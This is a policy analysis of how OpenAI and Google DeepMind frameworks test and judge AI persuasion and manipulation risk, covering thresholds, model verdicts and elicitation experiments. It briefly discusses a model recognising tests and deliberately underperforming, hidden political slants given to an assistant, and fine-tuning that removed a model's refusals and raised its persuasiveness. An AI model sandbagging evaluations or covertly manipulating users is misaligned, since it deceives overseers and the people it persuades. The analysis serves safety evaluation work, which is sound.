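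Google also uses alert thresholds, which should warn it that a model may reach the full threshold before the next thorough assessment. It can base them on test results, expert judgement and other information. If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses how close the model is to the full threshold and prepares a response. It usually adds safeguards, but if it judges that the model is still far from dangerous, it may change the alert threshold instead.

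A company can have good reasons to change its alert threshold after a test sets it off. An early test might have triggered the alert because the cards used for comparison were weak, for example. But the company needs to explain the change in detail, or outsiders can't tell whether it is a correction or an excuse. This matters more for manipulation than for cyberattacks because the full threshold for manipulation is so open to interpretation.

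The 2026 version introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which are meant to catch significant but less than severe harm. Google set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for risks from AI research and misaligned models. It set none for manipulation, so a model that could cause this degree of harm by manipulating people wouldn't reach any threshold at this lower level.

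### What happens when a model reaches the threshold

If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google must show that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before it releases the model outside the company. The evidence must include a safety case, a structured argument that the release is acceptable. Google can consider how well the safeguards resist attack, how many people will get access, what rival models can already do and how often misuse has occurred. These requirements don't apply to internal use or further development. By contrast, a model that reached OpenAI's critical level in 2023 would have had its development stopped as well.

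Google also recommends a minimum level of security against theft for each threshold. For manipulation this is "Security level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to the second level of a scale by the research organisation RAND. Possible measures include background checks, round-the-clock incident response and a team that looks for insider threats.

Google gives two reasons for not recommending stronger security: the harms would unfold relatively slowly, and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. It recommends the same level for its cyber threshold and its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so it isn't treating manipulation as less worthy of protection. It recommends stronger security only for its thresholds for AI that speeds up or automates AI research.

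The evidence on social defences is mixed. Corrections and disclosure have worked in some experiments, but warnings didn't remove the advantage of matched political ads. Because the harm is slow, people have more time to respond, but only if they notice it. If the target is one senior official, there may be no public debate in which anyone could offer a correction.

Google acknowledges that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage and that the threshold may change substantially. This describes the evidence fairly, but it also makes the threshold quite different from a commitment to act at a known point, because much depends on how the company interprets a few words when a model approaches the threshold.

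### Comparing the rules

An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a campaign uses a model to hold tailored conversations with 200,000 voters and narrowly wins a national election it would otherwise have lost.

OpenAI's 2023 scale could have rated the model high because of its effect on the election, whether or not its arguments were honest. The 2025 framework doesn't cover this case, though OpenAI could ban the campaign for breaking its usage rules. Under the documents that refer to manipulation, the outcome depends largely on how the model persuaded the voters. If it invented figures or frightened people, both OpenAI's 2026 definition and Google's threshold might apply, although Google would also need to find harm at severe scale. If the model gave accurate information and the campaign was open about using it, probably neither would apply.

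| Framework | How it treats persuasion | Does it name tailoring? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Four levels | No | High blocks release and critical also blocks development, until safeguards reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Left out | No | Usage rules, investigations and account bans |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Lists harmful manipulation, without tiers | Not in its definition | Mainly monitoring after release |
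| Google, April 2026 | One exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation | No, but requires interaction with the model | A safety case before external release, and security level 2+ |

The narrower term describes what most people object to better than "persuasion" does, since few would want to block a model for explaining housing policy convincingly. But the narrower term makes testing harder, because evaluators must establish how the model changed people's minds as well as how much. In Google DeepMind's study, experts and lay raters often disagreed about borderline examples, so a developer could reasonably conclude from the same conversations either that its model was manipulative or that it was merely persuasive.

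A developer's safety framework may not cover persuasion. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers whose policies set capability thresholds, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI is included because of its thresholds for risks other than persuasion.

### Whether persuasion belongs in these frameworks

The best argument for OpenAI's current approach is that the danger depends heavily on how someone uses a model. The same model might be useless to a campaign whose messages 98% of voters ignore but very useful to someone with access to a minister's daily briefings. Developers can't observe those conditions in a test before release, whereas monitoring at least shows them how people are using the model. The influence operations that OpenAI has exposed had small audiences, which is consistent with this view, although the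 most successful operations may have gone undetected.

A developer can both test a model and monitor its use, and can use the test results to decide how closely to monitor and whether to release a new model to everyone at once. Testing would also provide a record of how persuasive models are becoming. If developers stop testing until they find visible harm, they will have no earlier measurements to help explain it. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the developer has to decide before release, because it can't monitor or withdraw the copies afterwards.

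There is a good case for keeping persuasion in the frameworks, at least as something to test regularly. The case for a fixed threshold that blocks release is weaker, because nobody has shown which test result would correspond to severe harm. OpenAI could sensibly have put persuasion on its research list in 2025. Google's exploratory threshold is fairly close to that approach in practice, since Google continues to test for persuasion without having settled on a standard.

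Even a much clearer threshold would not cover persuasion by the company itself. Google's manipulation threshold concerns misuse of a released or stolen model by outsiders, and Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by insiders. If the company gave its own assistant a hidden political slant, as researchers did with basic income, those measures would do little to stop it. The people who gave the instruction would already have access, and the same company would decide whether the model was safe to release.

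## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

A persuasion test produces a number, such as an odds ratio or a shift in points, but a developer's threshold is usually a description in words, so someone at the company has to judge whether the number fits it. OpenAI and Google have published enough about three of these judgements to show roughly how they made them, but they did not publish the number that would have changed any of the three.

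| Model and verdict | Main evidence | Published cut-off | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024): borderline medium | Changes in opinion, compared with professional writers and human speakers | None, though OpenAI set thresholds in advance | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the rating |
| Deep research (February 2025): medium | Ratings of replies to Reddit posts, and two games against GPT-4o | None | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
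| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025): below the manipulation threshold | Changes in belief and behaviour, compared with cards | None | Google DeepMind, which names no person or group |

### GPT-4o's borderline rating

OpenAI set its thresholds for GPT-4o before it had the results. Setting them in advance stops a company from changing them to suit a model it wants to release. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk, while the text version "marginally" crossed from low to medium. But outsiders can't check either rating without knowing the thresholds.

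GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips and still counted as low risk, so a model probably had to come close to matching a person to reach medium risk. This is only a guess, because OpenAI may have set the threshold in percentage points rather than as a share of the human effect.

The text result is harder to interpret. GPT-4o did better than the professional writers in three of twelve comparisons, but OpenAI didn't explain whether a lead had to be statistically significant to count. If any lead counted, an equally persuasive model would have won about six, so three is a slightly poor result. If only significant leads counted, chance would usually produce none, and three would be decent evidence that GPT-4o was better on some topics.

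The difference between low and medium had little practical effect, since OpenAI's framework allowed it to release models at either level. The persuasion score did raise GPT-4o's overall rating to medium, because OpenAI uses the highest rating in any category and the other three were low. The independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research also tested GPT-4o, but for autonomy and scheming instead of persuasion, and after OpenAI had released the text version.

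### Deep research and the developer interface

For deep research, OpenAI's Preparedness team used "indicators", which link test results to risk levels. When a model reaches or seems to be nearing an indicator, the Safety Advisory Group analyses the data further before settling on a rating. OpenAI didn't publish the indicators for persuasion.

Deep research's test results were mixed. Its replies to Reddit posts scored between the 80th and 90th percentile of human replies, and it got GPT-4o to pay in 36% of MakeMePay games. But it won only 24% of MakeMeSay games, compared with 62% for o3-mini. OpenAI rated deep research as medium without explaining how much each test counted. It also didn't say whether passing the 95th percentile on the Reddit test, its mark for clearly superhuman performance, would have meant a high rating.

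The system card also caused some confusion about why OpenAI initially released the model only in ChatGPT and not through the API, which lets developers build a model into their own software. An API matters for persuasion because a campaign can use it to automate thousands of conversations. All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API* quotes the first version of the card, in which OpenAI said it planned to keep the model out of the API until it had rethought how to assess persuasion risk.

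According to an update to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*, OpenAI then said that it had worded the card incorrectly and that its persuasion research was separate from the API decision. The corrected card's discussion of persuasion doesn't mention the API. It would therefore be wrong to cite deep research as a model that OpenAI held back because of a persuasion test.

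One of OpenAI's reasons for thinking that deep research was badly suited to mass persuasion was that users could make only a limited number of requests. OpenAI later weakened that reason by making deep research versions of o3 and o4-mini available through the API, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*. By then it had removed persuasion from its framework. OpenAI sets the request limits and can raise them at any time, so a risk assessment that depends on them needs repeating when they change.

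### Gemini 3 Pro's verdict

Google DeepMind based its verdict mainly on whether Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour. It gave less weight to how often the model used manipulative tactics, because the company's threshold concerns what someone could achieve by misusing the model. An outside group tested the model with about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This is some evidence about how readily the model would help with misuse, but not about whether it would persuade anyone.

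A verdict is easier to check when the developer gives figures, as the same document does for cyberattacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, enough to reach the alert threshold. It solved none of 13 newer and more realistic challenges, so Google DeepMind concluded that it was below the full threshold. With these figures, a reader can dispute the conclusion, for example by arguing that 13 challenges are too few. For manipulation, Google DeepMind reported only that the results were not near the alert threshold.

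Google DeepMind also applies a safety margin. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it treats the model as though it might have. This rule is sensible, but it requires looking at the whole confidence interval, not just the point estimate.

Suppose the alert threshold were an odds ratio of 5. According to a later model card, Gemini 3 Pro's highest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6. Suppose also that this figure was for people changing sides, that 31% of card readers did so, and that a little under half of the participants started on the opposite side. The 95% interval would then run from about 2.1 to 6.2, so the true value could still be above the threshold even though the estimate is below it. The real threshold may be much higher than 5, in which case it would be reasonable to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

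### From survey answers to severe harm

Estimating how much harm a model could cause takes more than a precise measure of how persuasive it is. The harm also depends on how many people the persuader can reach, how many of them engage, how long the effect lasts and whether they act on it. Opponents will usually argue back, and some of the harm might have happened without the model.

Each of the three assessments covered only part of this. OpenAI measured how long the effect of GPT-4o's voice lasted and considered the cost of reaching people with deep research. Google DeepMind measured petition signatures and donations. None estimated how many people would choose to engage or how much opposing messages would reduce the effect.

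The eight-week experiment on basic income offers a way to see how much these factors matter. Its hidden arguments moved about 1 percentage point more people to the promoted side, while a single overt conversation moved 21 points more. Imagine applying each method to a million people, with the hidden version reaching everyone and only 2% agreeing to an overt conversation:

hidden: 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 extra answers on the promoted side

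overt: 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.21 = 4,200 extra answers

The weaker method changes more answers because it reaches 50 times as many people. The two methods would change the same number of answers if uptake of the overt conversation were 0.01 / 0.21, or about 4.8%.

These figures depend on generous assumptions. The hidden version requires a million people to use an assistant for eight weeks while someone else controls its instructions. Only the company running the assistant, or someone who had tampered with it, could arrange that. Any campaign could offer overt conversations, but the people who accept may be harder or easier to persuade than paid participants. The hidden effect is also very uncertain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the result could be anything from 16,000 fewer answers on the promoted side to 37,000 more.

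Answering a question about basic income is also very different from voting. An answer takes little effort, whereas a voter has to turn up and choose a candidate who has positions on many other issues. The table continues the calculation to an election several months later.

| Extra people on the promoted side, per million | Hidden | Overt |
|---|---|---|
| In the survey | 10,000 | 4,200 |
| Still persuaded at the election | 10,000 | 630 |
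| Who vote (60%) | 6,000 | 378 |
| Whose vote depends on this issue (10%) | 600 | 38 |
| Left after opposing messages (half) | 300 | 19 |
| Whom the persuader couldn't have won without the model | 300 | 5–10 |

The 60%, 10% and half are invented figures. In this example, the hidden method's effect doesn't fade because the assistant keeps making its arguments, while the overt method's effect fades by 85%, as in the UK experiments with expert persuaders. The last row for the overt method uses the cost estimate by Chen and colleagues, which implies that a campaign without AI would have won 48% to 75% as many people for the same money. The hidden method has no obvious human equivalent, although a company that runs a search engine or news feed could slant what it shows people instead.

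Three hundred votes per million would decide only an extremely close election, and a changed election result isn't severe harm in itself. The calculation also doesn't apply to an attack on one official, where the outcome depends on whether that person acts.

Google DeepMind has done more to connect tests to harm for cyberattacks than for manipulation. It studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked experts to estimate what each phase cost and how much of it AI could automate. For manipulation, it started from the kinds of harm that El-Sayed and colleagues describe, and its own experts chose the areas where severe harm seemed least unlikely.

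A developer could study past influence campaigns and frauds in the same way as cyberattacks. If writing messages made up 10% of a campaign's costs, a model that wrote them for free would save only a tenth of the budget. The model could still make a bigger difference by persuading more of the people the campaign reached, and persuasion tests would help to estimate that effect.

### Testing more than the released model

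A released model may refuse to write political propaganda, but an attacker might get round its refusals or train it further. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that companies should test models before adding safety measures, to see what the models can do without them, and again afterwards, to see whether the measures work. Most companies reported only one of these tests.

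Removing refusals is only part of elicitation, as an October 2026 experiment with 835 Americans shows. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had already altered to refuse less, but that still rejected an instruction to make text more persuasive. Training it on conspiracy websites made it comply. The researchers then trained it on arguments from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion test, and finally trained it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim.

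| Text that participants read | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama after training on persuasive arguments as well | 0.178 |
| Llama after all three stages | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

The model already complied after the first stage, but the second stage, training on persuasive arguments, increased its persuasive effect by another 0.30 standard deviations (P = 0.006). The third stage made no significant difference. A developer testing only the original model would have measured its refusals, and would still have missed much of its persuasive ability by stopping once it complied. The second stage didn't need a large model or a secret dataset, so an attacker with fairly modest resources could probably do something similar.

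The result for GPT-4 is less reliable. On average, its texts did no better than the neutral ones, but they did 0.10 to 0.15 points better in a second analysis that accounts for people's initial attitudes. These results are hard to reconcile. In both analyses, the benefit of training on persuasive arguments is about 0.075 points for people with typical initial attitudes. The researchers measured attitudes straight after each text and hadn't preregistered the study, so the study is worth repeating.

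This experiment casts doubt on how OpenAI tested deep research. OpenAI reported persuasion results only for the released version, reasoning that because the model didn't refuse these tasks, its scores showed the most it could do. But a model that never refuses can still become more persuasive with training. OpenAI acknowledged elsewhere in the system card that its results were a lower bound and that further fine-tuning might reveal greater capabilities.

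OpenAI also turned off web browsing for both games. That makes sense when the target is GPT-4o, which has no personal history to look up. But an attacker targeting a real person would want browsing, and OpenAI warned in the same card that deep research could make it easier to assemble personal information from across the internet. The tests therefore left out the ability that would probably help most with tailoring.

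Developers may now be less obliged to do this kind of testing. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company's 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he welcomed the update overall.

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a section on this, but its assessment of manipulation has no section with the same title. A persuasion test could check for this by comparing how well the model persuades in conversations that look like experiments and in ones that look like ordinary use.

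### A checklist for persuasion claims

Seven questions cover most of what a reader needs to know about a claim that a model is or isn't dangerously persuasive. The table applies them to Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro.

| Question | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|
| What is the comparison group? | People who read cards with common arguments. There were no human persuaders. |
| Does the test measure the added effect of tailoring? | No. It didn't compare tailored arguments with generic ones. |
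| How hard did the testers try to elicit persuasion? | They told the model to persuade and offered it manipulative tactics. They describe no training to make it more persuasive. |
| What is the outcome? | Changes in stated belief, and willingness to sign a petition or donate. |
| Who took part? | 610 people in the UK, recruited through the online platform Prolific. |
| How long did the effect last? | The assessment gives no later measurement. |
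| Did the developer set a cut-off beforehand, and publish it? | It used an alert threshold but didn't publish the value. |

The assessment's main strength is its choice of outcomes, because it measured behaviour as well as belief. Its evidence supports the claim that Gemini 3 Pro, when told to manipulate people, usually changes more minds than a set of cards does. The evidence that the model is safely below the threshold is much weaker, because readers can't see the cut-off and the testers didn't try training the model to persuade.

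Google DeepMind could fix some of these gaps with little effort. Publishing the alert threshold would require no new testing, and contacting the same participants a month later would show how much of the effect remained. Measuring tailoring would take more work. On the same assumptions as in the earlier examples, detecting an added effect of 3 points would require about 800 more people, with the model seeing a profile for half of them.
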